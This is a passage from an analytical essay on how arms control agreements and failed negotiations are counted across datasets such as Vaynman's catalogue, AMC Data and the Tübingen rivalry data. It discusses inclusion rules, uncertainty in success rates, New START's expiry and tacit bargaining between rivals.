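They then combined these into a score from 0 to 100, giving the number of mechanisms and the depth of access the most weight.

| Agreement | Score |
| --- | --- |
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 |
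| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

The top of the table is believable, but the bottom is odd. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, scores slightly higher than the Antarctic Treaty, which lets observers from its leading members inspect any station at any time. Perhaps the index gives too much weight to having several weak mechanisms rather than one strong one. Miars and colleagues let users change the weights and see how the ranking changes. Differences of a few points should not count for much. Both this index and the four-level classification came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and neither is as authoritative as the centre's own coding.

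The charts in the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data* also track membership. They separate states that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty from those that ratified it or joined later, and show how many eligible states had not committed themselves. Eligibility matters because a state that became independent in 1991 could not have joined in 1968. These figures should be cited with a date, since Sánchez García and colleagues found 33 states in the data that had signed the Arms Trade Treaty without ratifying it, while current UN records show 25.

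### Collections built for other questions

The other datasets cannot replace the two main catalogues, but each adds something they lack. Kreps lists every arms control agreement proposed after 1945, including proposals that failed.

The Continent of International Law project, or COIL, drew a random sample of agreements from the UN Treaty Series on subjects from trade to security. The sample can show how arms control agreements differ in design from other treaties, but not how many arms control agreements there are. COIL's *Data Files* include the list of agreements by subject, a glossary and the full coding instructions. COIL was unusually careful to keep two coding tasks separate. One group of coders judged what problem the states were trying to solve, such as a temptation to cheat or uncertainty about each other's behaviour. A different group answered more than 500 questions about the agreement's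 design. If the same people had done both, they might have seen inspections in a treaty and concluded that the states must have feared cheating.

The Tübingen dataset is the only one of these that starts from a list of rivals. Bernauer and colleagues took the 125 pairs of states that were strategic rivals at some point from 1939 onwards and looked for security agreements that both states in a pair had joined between 1945 and 2006. They found 303 confidence-building measures, which they define as reciprocal measures that reduce the potential for military surprise. Of these, 187 are bilateral treaties, 61 multilateral treaties and 55 international organisations.

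They scored each measure from 1 to 5 by how much it should build confidence, on the theory that a costly commitment is more convincing than a cheap one:

| Level | What it involves | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | One exchange of information | A China–India agreement on keeping the peace along their disputed border |
| 2 | One written limit on behaviour | The 1992 India–Pakistan declaration against chemical weapons |
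| 3 | Regular exchanges of information | The 1972 US–Soviet agreement on preventing incidents at sea |
| 4 | Continuing limits with verification | The 1991 Argentina–Brazil agreement on purely peaceful nuclear energy |
| 5 | Joint defence or foreign policy | NATO |

The table includes NATO, so 303 is not a count of arms control agreements. An alliance may calm relations between two of its members, such as Greece and Turkey, but its purpose is to pool military strength. Another level 5 example is a 1989 air defence agreement between the United States and West Germany. It appears in a dataset on rivals because the two countries were at war until 1945, although by 1989 they had been allies for more than thirty years.

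The 125 pairs produce 5,959 dyad-years, but these include years after a rivalry had ended, because Bernauer and colleagues wanted to see how former enemies build peace. They also recorded no exit date for most measures. The United States withdrew in 2002 from the treaty that limited missile defences, but a treaty like that could still count as active until the data end in 2006. Dividing the measures by the dyad-years would therefore include lapsed agreements in the numerator and years after rivalries had ended in the denominator.

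### Five agreements under three rules

Five well-known agreements show how much a dataset's contents depend on its inclusion rule. In the Rush–Bagot Agreement of 1817, Britain and the United States limited their warships on the Great Lakes a little over two years after fighting a war there. The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 capped the German army at 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons and bans all other members from having them. The hotline agreement of 1963 gave Washington and Moscow a direct line for use in a crisis. SALT I froze the number of missile launchers each side had.

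The table applies Vaynman's rule, the Tübingen rule and a stricter rule that requires two states, rivals at the time, to both accept negotiated limits on their weapons.

| Agreement | Vaynman: any written restraint between actual or potential enemies | Tübingen: security measure that both rivals joined, 1945–2006 | Strict: negotiated limits on the weapons of both rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
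| Rush–Bagot, 1817 | Yes | No, too early | Yes |
| Versailles, 1919 | Yes | No, too early | No, the victors imposed it on one side |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Yes | Yes, once both rivals have signed | Depends on the pair |
| Hotline, 1963 | Yes | Yes | No, it limits no weapons |
| SALT I, 1972 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 2 or 3 |

SALT I is the only one of the five that clearly passes every test. It is also the kind of agreement most people think of when they hear "arms control", which may be why the broader totals seem surprisingly high.

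Whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty counts under the strict rule depends on the pair of rivals. Iran and Iraq were rivals when they signed it in 1968, and both gave up the right to build nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union signed on the same day and promised to negotiate about disarmament, but the treaty set no limit on either arsenal.

Whether the hotline counts as arms control is less clear than the table suggests. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy labels it a confidence- and security-building measure, and the Federation of American Scientists classes it as risk reduction, yet both include it in their lists of arms control agreements. It also fits Schelling and Halperin's broad definition. The hotline should be counted when the question is whether rivals can cooperate at all, but it is not relevant to whether they can stop an arms race, because both sides can go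 on building missiles while they keep the line open.

### Imposed terms, rules of war and very large treaties

Treaties that victors impose can quickly raise the count of agreements, because one war may produce several. After the First World War, the Allies wrote military limits into separate treaties with Germany, Austria, Hungary, Bulgaria and the Ottoman Empire. Vaynman has good reason to include such terms, since the winners still had to decide how to monitor a state that might rearm. But Germany accepted the limits because it had lost the war, which is almost no evidence of whether two undefeated rivals could have agreed to stop building. Leaving imposed terms in the numerator therefore makes voluntary agreement look more common than it was.

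Even for one imposed treaty, totals can differ depending on whether agreements are counted at signature or at ratification. The United States signed the Treaty of Versailles, but the Senate refused to approve it. The United States and Germany therefore count as a pair with an agreement only if signature is enough.

Rules on the conduct of war also fit this broad definition, but many of them leave states free to arm. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war but not their production. Britain and Germany both ratified it and still had stocks of poison gas during the Second World War. Each may have refrained from using it partly because the other could retaliate, so the protocol could have worked as a rule of war without slowing an arms race. It should therefore be counted among efforts to restrain war rather than as a limit on weapons that ended an arms race.

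A large treaty is one entry in a list of agreements, but it can supply nearly all the entries in a dataset that lists each pair of participating states separately. The Non-Proliferation Treaty produces 18,145 pairs. Tefera and colleagues report that 111 states signed the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which makes 6,105 pairs. If a researcher combined it with ten bilateral treaties, each between a different pair, the convention would supply 6,105 of the 6,115 entries, or 99.8%. An average across those entries would almost entirely reflect one treaty. It would also be of little use for studying great-power rivalry, because the United States, Russia and China did not sign the convention.

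Large treaties also have many starting dates, because the Tübingen rule counts a treaty as beginning for two rivals in the first year when both belong to it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty begins in 1968 for the United States and the Soviet Union, but in 1992 for the United States and China, when China joined. It has not begun for India and Pakistan, which have never joined. The rule is sensible, but the data may show an apparent burst of cooperation in a year when nobody negotiated anything and a single state with many rivals joined an old treaty.

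The Tübingen data cover only rivals, so a treaty can add at most 125 pairs, however many states join it. Bernauer and colleagues also code whether each measure is bilateral, regional or global, so users can exclude the large treaties. Removing the international organisations reduces the 303 measures to 248, and removing the multilateral treaties as well leaves 187. These 187 still include border settlements and defence cooperation between allies, and a researcher would have to read the individual treaties to find out how many limit weapons.

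## How failed and abandoned negotiations are recorded

A list of treaties doesn't show how often attempts at arms control succeed, because it omits the attempts that failed. Two rivals with one treaty between them may have signed it at the first attempt or after twenty failures, and two with no treaty may have negotiated for years or never raised the subject. Calculating a success rate therefore also requires a record of failed negotiations, which seldom leave a signed text to collect.

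Research on trade shows how many failed negotiations a list of concluded agreements can leave out. Konken (2021), in *Choosing not to Conclude*, traced American and Canadian attempts to negotiate preferential trade agreements between 1980 and 2020, using press releases, archived government websites and leaked diplomatic cables. Of the 68 attempts, 31 (46%) failed. Earlier research had covered only concluded agreements.

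### The four stages

Rivals who have no arms control agreement in force may have stopped at any of four stages. They may have made no proposal at all. One side may have made a proposal that the other refused to discuss, as in 1964, when the United States suggested freezing the number of missiles and bombers that carry nuclear weapons. They may have negotiated seriously and failed to agree. Or they may have signed an agreement that never entered into force, such as SALT II.

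Arms control agreements seem to fail after signature more often than trade agreements do. Konken found only one trade agreement that failed at ratification, the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which the United States signed but never ratified. Two of the six main agreements limiting American and Soviet or Russian long-range nuclear weapons, SALT II and START II, never entered into force.

### What the arms control sources record

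Kreps's dataset comes closest to covering every stage from proposal onward, because it lists agreements that states proposed after 1945 as well as those they signed. An entry with no signature date is a proposal that failed, and an entry with a signature date but no date of entry into force is an agreement that stalled. The dates don't show whether a rival dismissed a failed proposal in a day or both sides negotiated it for years. Kreps's description of the data gives no total, so it doesn't provide a ready-made failure rate.

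Vaynman's statistical analysis includes pairs of states that signed nothing, but it doesn't record how far their negotiations got. A year of hard bargaining without a signature counts the same as a year without talks. Vaynman notes that agreement is often very hard to reach or "seems unrealistic to pursue". Both cases are coded as zero, as is a third, in which two states trust each other enough to hold back without a written agreement.

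This limits what researchers can learn from the data. Vaynman finds that agreements are more likely when one side has had a change of leader or public unrest. Such upheaval could lead rivals to attempt agreements more often, or it could make their attempts more likely to succeed. Researchers would need a record of attempts to distinguish between these explanations.

Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) has a 44-row table of historical attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian bans on poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Most of the entries are rules that were adopted. Scharre and Lamberth call an attempt successful if it restrained what states did, so most of their failures are rules that broke down. For example, they count the 1899 ban on projectiles filled with poison gas as a failure because armies used gas in the First World War,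 even though the negotiators had reached an agreement.

Only one row of the table, on efforts to ban submarines in 1899 and 1921–22, describes an attempt that produced no binding rule. Three more describe tacit restraint, and the other 40 describe adopted rules. Using the table to measure how often attempts at a written rule produce one would therefore give 40 out of 41, or 98%, which is unrealistically high.

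The rows also differ greatly in how much they cover. One covers five agreements between Washington and Moscow, from SALT I to New START, while another covers Henry VIII's limits on gun ownership by his subjects. The table is much more useful for studying whether rules last than for counting negotiations. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, which compares 22 cases since the end of the First World War, also uses "failure" to describe agreements that did not work.

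### How other fields collect failed talks

Alliance negotiations are a closer parallel to arms control than trade talks are, because they concern military secrets and governments often hold them in private. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) added original data on failed alliance negotiations to an existing database of alliance treaties. Poast found the failed negotiations in published diplomatic histories, which drew on archival work historians had already done. Searching foreign ministry archives directly would have taken far too long, even for one country.

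An extended version of the data covers 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945 that involved at least one European power. Of these, 181 ended in an alliance and 127, or 41%, did not. The major powers reached agreement less often than the smaller ones. Russia, Germany, France, Austria and Britain succeeded in only 41% to 54% of the negotiations they joined, while Serbia, Poland, Greece and Bulgaria had substantially higher rates. This may be because large states have the diplomats and the motive to start more negotiations, including unpromising ones.

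The political scientist Eric Min did something similar for talks between states at war. His *Words of War* uses more than 350 sources to record, day by day, whether the two sides were negotiating in 92 wars between 1823 and 2003. Talks counted if they involved officially appointed representatives and included an exchange or assessment of offers about ending the fighting, even if the talks were secret or the sides were insincere. Corridor chats at the United Nations and offers of mediation that the warring states refused did not count.

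Min found 189 separate periods of negotiation, of which 49 (26%) ended the war and 140 did not. Those 49 negotiations ended 53% of the 92 wars. The success rate per negotiation is lower than the rate per war largely because the same enemies negotiated repeatedly.

The number of periods depends in turn on when a pause counts as the end of a negotiation. Min treats a recess as part of the same negotiation if the two sides agreed on a date to meet again. The Korean War talks broke down in August 1951, resumed in October, broke down again a year later, resumed in April 1953, and ended the war that July. Min counts two failures and one success. Konken treats trade talks as abandoned only after two and a half years without a meeting, and under that rule the Korean talks would count as one success and no failures.

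### A rule for counting attempts

Researchers could adapt these methods to arms control. The rule below keeps Min's requirement that officials discuss actual terms and Konken's way of deciding when talks are dead. It drops Konken's requirement of a public announcement because that requirement would exclude most secret diplomacy.

- **Proposal:** an official representative offers a rival a specific limit on weapons, forces or military behaviour, and a dated document or a reliable history confirms it.
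- **Negotiation:** officials from both sides discuss the terms at least once, in person, in writing or through a mediator.
- **Merging:** later rounds belong to the same negotiation if the main rivals and the weapons under discussion stay the same and no gap between meetings exceeds two and a half years.
- **End:** a negotiation succeeds when the rivals sign, and fails when two and a half years pass without a meeting. The coder dates the failure to the last meeting.

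Under this rule, a walkout does not end a negotiation if talks resume within two and a half years, because delegations often come back. The Soviet Union left the talks on intermediate-range missiles in 1983, returned to arms talks in 1985 and signed the INF Treaty in 1987, which counts as one success. If the longest permitted gap were a year, the same history would count as one failure and one success. The two-and-a-half-year limit has no special basis in arms control, so a careful study would also report its results for shorter and longer gaps.

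Without a limit, successive negotiations could be merged into one attempt indefinitely. Bennett (2025), in *Evolution of Treaties*, interviewed 21 negotiators, diplomats and other experts, and concludes that arms control is best seen as a series of ongoing conversations, with most treaties decades in the making. That may well be how the people involved experience it, but counting attempts that way would make all of American and Soviet arms control a single attempt, which is too few to calculate a rate.

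Some negotiations also produce less than either side sought. In *Roundtable XII-7* (Fuhrmann, Kim and colleagues, 2021), Brett Ashley Leeds, one of the reviewers of Poast's later book on alliance talks, asks whether talks about a defence pact have failed if they end in only a promise to consult. The equivalent in arms control would be talks on missile cuts that produce only a hotline. A coder should record what the rivals proposed as well as what they signed, so that users can decide whether the lesser agreement counts.

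### One conference or many failures

The World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932 under the League of Nations, with 61 states attending. France proposed putting the most powerful weapons at the League's disposal. In June, the American president Herbert Hoover proposed cutting armies by about a third and abolishing tanks and bombers. Germany, whose forces were still limited by the Treaty of Versailles, stopped attending that summer because the other powers would not grant it equal rights. It returned after they accepted the principle in December. In March 1933, the British prime minister Ramsay MacDonald proposed a ceiling on the number of troops for each European country. Germany left for good in October 1933, after Hitler had come to power, and the conference petered out in November 1934 without an agreement.

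The table shows how many failures a researcher would count in this history under different rules. The last column gives the success rate if the dataset also includes ten other attempts, five of them successful.

| What the researcher counts | Failures | Success rate with ten other attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed treaties only | 0 | 50% |
| The conference as a whole | 1 | 45% |
| Each period before a German departure | 2 | 42% |
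| Each of the three plans above | 3 | 38% |
| Each pair of states that attended | 1,830 | 0.3% |

Counting every pair inflates the total, as it does for large treaties. Choosing among a count of one, two or three is harder. Under the rule above, the conference counts as one failed negotiation between France and Germany, because Germany's first absence lasted only a few months. The date of failure is October 1933, when the two last negotiated there, rather than the end of the conference a year later.

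The rule also moves the starting date back to 1926. A preparatory commission that included Germany worked on a draft treaty from 1926 to 1930, and the conference began only 14 months later, so the French and German attempt lasted more than seven years. If the rule didn't require the main rivals to stay the same, the attempt would also include the League's draft treaty of 1923 and its protocol of 1924, which both linked disarmament to promises of collective defence and were both rejected by Britain. The resulting single failure would be hard to explain, because it would combine a British refusal to guarantee other countries' security with a dispute over German equality.

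Scharre and Lamberth's table has no row for the conference, although few attempts at arms control have involved so many governments.

### Secret talks, propaganda and selection

Successful negotiations usually end in a published text, but failed ones can stay secret, which can make the success rate look higher than it is. If rivals sign ten agreements, fail openly ten times and fail secretly another ten, the visible success rate is 50% and the true one is 33%. Bennett reports that states do much of their preparatory work in private, often years before official negotiations begin, so some of that work must fail without outsiders ever hearing of it.

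This problem is probably worse for recent decades, because historians find secret talks when archives open. Min's data run to 2003, but the last secret negotiation in them took place in 1965. Warring governments probably did not stop talking in secret after that. Likewise, a rising success rate for arms control could mean only that later failures are still classified.

Counting propaganda offers as attempts makes arms control look harder than it is. In 1927, for example, the Soviet Union proposed to the League of Nations' preparatory commission that all states abolish all their armed forces, and many delegates regarded the offer as a publicity exercise. Separating proposals from negotiations removes many such offers, but governments can also take part in talks only for show. Coders of arms control could partly check for this by recording who wanted the negotiation, which is easier to establish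 than whether anyone was sincere. In Min's data on wars, 34% of negotiations ended the war when the warring states sought talks themselves, compared with 14% when outsiders had pressed them to talk.

A proposal can favour the state that makes it and still be a serious offer rather than propaganda. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims of arms control negotiations: disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side. It argues that the Nixon administration pursued all three at once in the talks that led to the 1972 treaty on missile defences. A coder who excluded every self-serving proposal would therefore have excluded one that led to a treaty.

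The hardest bias to correct arises because governments choose whether to negotiate. They tend to open talks when they see some prospect of success, so rivals who negotiate are not typical of all rivals. Even if half of all negotiations ended in a treaty, rivals who have never negotiated might not have an even chance if they started.

The same selection can hide the causes of failure. Scott Wolford, another reviewer in Fuhrmann and colleagues, points out that states take what they already know about each other into account before they negotiate, so those factors will seem to have little effect on whether the talks succeed. Suppose many rivals never propose limits because they know they could not accept inspectors. The rivals that do negotiate would then be mostly those that could tolerate inspections, and a study of their talks might find that inspections were seldom the obstacle. Testing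 Coe and Vaynman's explanation therefore requires evidence about rivals that made no proposal, which even a complete list of negotiations would not include.

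## What the counts show and how uncertain they are

No published study matches a list of arms races with the agreements that limited them, so nobody can yet say what share of races ended in arms control. Vaynman's catalogue lists about 225 agreements since 1713, AMC Data lists 128 since 1817, and Gibler and colleagues list 71 races between 1816 and 1993. Dividing agreements by races wouldn't give a success rate, because many of the agreements had nothing to do with a race.

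Coe and Vaynman call arms control "exceedingly rare", but they don't count races, attempts or agreements in their article or its online appendix. The appendix contains proofs, a version of their model in which both states can arm, and further historical evidence. For the Cold War, it compares two negotiations that failed with two similar ones that succeeded. They chose these pairs for contrast, so the even split doesn't indicate how often negotiations succeed.

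### What the 40% figure measures

According to the article, the arms races in its three settings account for "almost 40%" of all arming in the past two centuries. This is a share of military spending, not the share of negotiations that failed or the share of races that the theory explains.

Weighting arms races by spending can give a different failure rate from counting each race equally. Suppose there have been ten races, nine costing $10 billion each and one costing $60 billion. If only the $60 billion race ended in a treaty, 90% of the races would have failed to produce one, but those races would account for only 60% of the spending.

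Coe and Vaynman use the 40% figure to argue that their trade-off between transparency and security probably explains a substantial share of all failures, since it was sometimes severe in all three settings. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that the trade-off arose in some of the most expensive rivalries in history. Arms control may have failed for other reasons in smaller, cheaper races. The 40% also covers whole military budgets, including spending on forces that nobody proposed to limit and spending while treaties were in force.

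The figure is unrelated to the finding of Tefera and colleagues that nearly 40% of agreements have no oversight.

### Rates under different denominators

Kreps's list of agreements that states proposed after 1945 provides the closest thing to a published rate per attempt. *The Institutional Design of Arms Control* (Budlong 2021), a master's thesis that uses the list, reports that 29 of the list's 48 agreements entered into force. The best available figures for rivals are in the Tübingen data of Bernauer and colleagues, which include 187 bilateral security treaties and 5,959 dyad-years.

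| Denominator | Figures | Rate | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arms races | 5 of 71 (the 5 is invented) | 7% | Nobody has published the real numerator |
| Proposed agreements since 1945 | 29 of 48 | 60% | The list probably omits many failed proposals |
| Rival dyad-years, 1945–2006 | 187 in 5,959 | 3.1 treaties per 100 dyad-years | Many of the treaties do not limit weapons |

The first row shows how a researcher could calculate the rate per race after checking the history of each one. Five successes in 71 races would be 7%. Because 71 is a small number of cases, the researcher should also report a range. A common choice is the Wilson interval, which works better than the simplest textbook formula when successes are few:

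(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 5/71 and n = 71, the interval runs from about 3% to 15%. If none of the 71 races had ended in an agreement, the textbook formula would give an interval from 0% to 0%, which would imply that agreement is impossible. The Wilson interval would run from 0% to 5%.

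The 60% in the second row has a Wilson interval of 46% to 73%. It is close to the success rates for alliance negotiations (59%, from Poast) and trade negotiations (54%, from Konken). The comparison is rough because Kreps's dates show which agreements took effect, while Poast and Konken counted negotiations that produced an agreement. Still, if all three figures were reliable, arms control would be rare mainly because rivals seldom make serious proposals.

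The 60% rate is probably too high. Failed proposals are harder to find than treaties, and if the list had missed another 48 of them, the rate would be 29 out of 96, or 30%. The list also includes the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries voluntarily coordinate their controls on nuclear trade, which is very different from persuading a rival to give up missiles.

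The rate in the third row is an upper limit for bilateral arms control, since many of the 187 treaties do not limit weapons. If a quarter of them, or about 47, limited weapons, the rate would fall to 0.8 per 100 dyad-years. Even at that rate, a fair number of rivals could eventually reach an agreement, because the data cover each pair for 48 years on average. If every pair had a constant 0.8% chance of signing such a treaty each year, about 32% of them would sign at least one over 48 years.

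### Why the real uncertainty is larger

The Wilson interval assumes that cases are independent, but arms races and agreements are not. When two alliances race against each other, a dataset may record several races that all share the same outcome. The American and Soviet agreements on long-range missiles and bombers are also connected, because each negotiation started from the limits and procedures of the last. Budlong cites a finding by Kreps that an agreement is more likely to become legally binding if it builds on an earlier one. Six agreements between Washington and Moscow therefore provide much less evidence about rivals in general than six agreements between six different pairs of rivals.

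Grouping connected cases gives a more realistic range. Suppose historians grouped the 71 races into 30 separate histories, two of which ended in an agreement. The rate would still be 7%, but the interval would widen to between 2% and 21%.

Disagreements about coding add further uncertainty that formulas for sampling error don't include. A strict researcher might accept only three of the five invented successes, which gives a rate of 4% and an interval of 1% to 12%. A more generous one might count ten successes and remove ten doubtful races from the list, which gives a rate of 16% and an interval of 9% to 28%. Both could defend their choices, and the upper end of the generous researcher's interval is almost twice that of the original.

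The method used to identify rivals has a similar effect. According to the *CBM Dataset Manual*, Thompson's method identifies 173 strategic rivalries since 1816, while Diehl and Goertz's method identifies 290 pairs of rivals. If 20 pairs on each list had signed an agreement, the rate would be 12% on the first and 7% on the second.

These ranges are wide, but even the most generous of the invented counts leaves most races without an agreement. To reach a rate of one half, a researcher would have to find about 35 races in the list that ended in arms control, and historians seem unlikely to have overlooked that many.

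### Whether 225 agreements is few

The totals fit Vaynman's description of arms control agreements as "just somewhat more frequent than interstate war". Her catalogue averages about 0.7 agreements a year and AMC Data about 0.6. Min counts 92 wars between 1823 and 2003, or 0.5 a year.

Whether this makes arms control rare depends on how often one would expect it. War is rare partly because rivals can usually find an outcome they both prefer to fighting. If they also gain by limiting their arms, they should reach agreements much more often than they go to war, and it is surprising that the two are almost equally common. The numbers are unsurprising if the gains are usually small.

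One reply is that 225 is a lot of agreements, especially since agreements can last much longer than wars. The Rush–Bagot Agreement has limited warships on the Great Lakes for more than two centuries, but it counts only once. Two rivals whose treaties keep expiring may sign half a dozen in the same time, so counting signatures can make the less successful pair look more cooperative.

This weakens the total as evidence that arms control is rare. However, the total also includes terms that victors imposed, treaties that ended wars, and hotlines and other measures that leave both sides free to build. Removing these would bring it well below 225. Many of the remaining agreements limit only one kind of weapon. Coe and Vaynman point out that the naval treaties between the world wars reduced spending on large warships for over a decade while other kinds of arming continued. A dataset that records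 only whether a race produced an agreement would count these treaties as a complete success.

Coe and Vaynman contrast arms control with arming, which they call "ubiquitous". That comparison makes almost any number of agreements look small, because nearly every state buys weapons every year, including those that have no rival or mainly fear rebellion at home. A fairer test would include only rivals that are arming against each other. By that test, negotiated limits on the main weapons in a race are probably still rare, but enemies fairly often cooperate on some military matter.

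### Trends over time

Most agreements since 1713 date from the second half of the twentieth century, so an average over the whole period also hides a large change. Coe and Vaynman suggest that agreements became more common because satellites and electronic eavesdropping let states check on each other without inspectors.

Another possible cause is the growth in the number of states that could sign agreements. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, so the number of possible pairs has risen from 1,275 to 18,528. Most of those pairs are not rivals, but decolonisation created new rivalries as well as new states. To test the monitoring explanation, researchers would need to check whether agreements became more common per pair of rivals, not only in total.

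More recent history also suggests that monitoring technology is not enough to produce agreements. Satellites kept improving after 2000, yet Budlong observes that new agreements became less frequent this century, and it is hard to see why better satellites would reduce the total number of agreements. Tefera and colleagues found a fall in independently verified agreements, but this is weaker evidence because better satellites could reduce the need for inspectors.

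The Alva Myrdal Centre publishes charts of new agreements and commitments by decade, and of withdrawals. Commitments can increase without new agreements, because states also join old treaties. The withdrawals chart is a running total, so a rising line doesn't by itself mean that states are leaving treaties more often. A more useful figure would be each decade's withdrawals as a share of the commitments then in force, though it would still miss treaties that expire, as New START did.

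### How long agreements last

In a thesis, Budlong studied which features help an agreement last. For each of the 29 agreements that entered into force, Budlong recorded which of four features it had: a body for settling disputes, provisions for verification, at least one nuclear-armed member, and a transfer of technology. Budlong classed agreements that lasted more than 24 years as long, then looked for combinations of features that they shared.

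The most surprising result was that agreements without verification tended to last longer. Budlong does not claim that the lack of verification caused this. A simpler explanation is that agreements that require less are easier to maintain, whether or not anyone verifies them. Seventeen of the 29 agreements have no verification, including the two groups of nuclear exporters, which had lasted 47 and 46 years. These groups are voluntary and require little of their members. Most of the agreements with verification are between Washington and Moscow, and several of those required large cuts and had expiry dates.

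The thesis also measures length in a problematic way. It treats an agreement as still in force if another one replaced it, so the SALT I freeze on missile launchers, which had a term of five years, could count as having lasted from 1972 until the thesis appeared in 2021. Recent agreements count as short because they haven't had time to reach 24 years. Budlong acknowledges that removing the cases that didn't fit the pattern, most of which were too recent, would leave no short agreements to compare with the long ones.

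Suppose four of ten agreements are recent and still in force, and five of the six older ones lasted more than 24 years. Counting the recent ones as short gives a success rate of 50%, while leaving them out gives 83%. Budlong recommends that future studies use a hazard model, which estimates the chance that an agreement will end in each year, given that it has survived so far. This avoids the choice because an agreement that is 11 years old and still in force contributes 11 years of survival, and the researcher doesn't have to guess when it will end.

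None of these methods shows whether states obeyed an agreement while it lasted. Budlong measures only how long an agreement remained in force, and a treaty can stay in force for years after one side starts to cheat.

American and Soviet (later Russian) limits on long-range nuclear weapons look rare when measured by how often they were signed, but fairly normal when measured by how long they were in force. The two countries signed six agreements in the 77 years after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, or one in about 8% of years. At least one agreement was in force from October 1972 to October 1977 and from December 1994 to February 2026, which is about 36 years, or 47% of the period.

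### New START after its expiry

New START limited the long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia could each deploy. They signed it in 2010 and extended it in 2021 by five years, the most it allowed. Russia later stopped allowing inspections but said it would respect the limits, according to PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*. The treaty therefore lost much of its verification before it expired.

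In September 2025, Vladimir Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's main limits informally for another year. Donald Trump called this a "good idea", but the United States never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Trump said that day that he wanted a new and better one. Six days later, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits only as long as the United States did.

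No treaty in force capped long-range missiles and bombers between 1977, when the SALT I freeze ended, and 1994, when START I took effect. SALT II never entered into force, so any limits during those 17 years rested on political promises. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* describes the present as the first time since 1972 that no treaty has capped strategic nuclear weapons, which is, strictly speaking, wrong. A researcher who counts only treaties in force should record both gaps as years without an agreement.

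Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said a successor to New START should cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including the shorter-range ones that New START left out, and address China's growing arsenal. China refused to join disarmament talks at this stage and said the two largest nuclear powers should make cuts first. In January, Trump said he would make a deal with Russia without China, but in February a State Department official said the United States had proposed multilateral talks.

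American and Russian officials met in Abu Dhabi just before the treaty expired and agreed to restore the high-level military dialogue that had stopped in 2021. They also reportedly discussed keeping to the limits for six months, but Liang notes that only the Russian side confirmed this.

Six months later, in August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026; roughly, "How America's 'better' became the enemy of the good") reported that there was no dialogue on a new treaty. On 28 September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that negotiations should have started "yesterday" and would take a long time, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

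In November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping had met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, writes that they also reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Such a shared aim might help start negotiations, but it doesn't restrict any weapons, so it shouldn't count as a successor to New START.

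## Restraint between rivals that no treaty records

If Russia and the United States both keep to New START's limits now that the treaty has expired, their restraint will not appear in any list of agreements. Rivals have limited their arms without a treaty in force before, and anyone counting cases of arms control has to decide whether to include such restraint.

Political scientists call the process tacit bargaining. George Downs and David Rocke define it in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* (1987) as a state's attempt to change a rival's choices through its own behaviour instead of through diplomacy. They add that states rarely rely on actions alone. The best-known examples also involved public statements, but the rivals never signed joint terms.

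### How tacit bargaining works

Two states that don't negotiate still have to settle on the same limit. Schelling (1980) studied this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two of them couldn't communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling argued that rivals likewise settle on limits that stand out. An army can tell whether its enemy has used any poison gas, but not whether the enemy has kept to a moderate amount. By the same reasoning, rivals should find it easier to stop all nuclear tests without a treaty than to keep to 14 a year.

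Each side must also gain by keeping to the limit. Suppose two rivals each get 0 in a year when both build weapons and 3 when both hold back. If only one builds, it gets 5 and the other gets −2. In a single year, each does better by building, whatever its rival does. But decisions about military budgets recur, as Oye (1985) points out in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*. A state that builds this year can therefore expect its rival to build next year.

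Let d be the value today of a payoff of 1 next year. If one violation leads to racing for good, holding back is worth 3/(1 − d), and building is worth 5 now and nothing afterwards. Holding back therefore pays if d is at least 0.4. The general condition is:

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Here T is the payoff from building alone, R the payoff from joint restraint and P the payoff from racing. According to Oye, leaders in their final term tend to value the future less. A state that could win a war by surprise attack may not have to worry about how its rival would respond next year.

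Intelligence agencies make mistakes, though the account so far assumes that each side sees exactly what the other builds. In *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control*, the 1990 book that develops their theory, Downs and Rocke conclude that a state that sees its rival imperfectly does best to respond in proportion and tolerate small deviations, so that one mistaken estimate does not restart the race.

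Economists had found a similar strategy for companies that quietly keep prices high. In Green and Porter's 1984 version, which Aoyagi (2009) describes, each company restricts its output as long as the market price stays above a threshold. If the price falls below it, perhaps because a company has cheated or demand is weak, they all compete for a fixed number of periods and then go back to cooperating.

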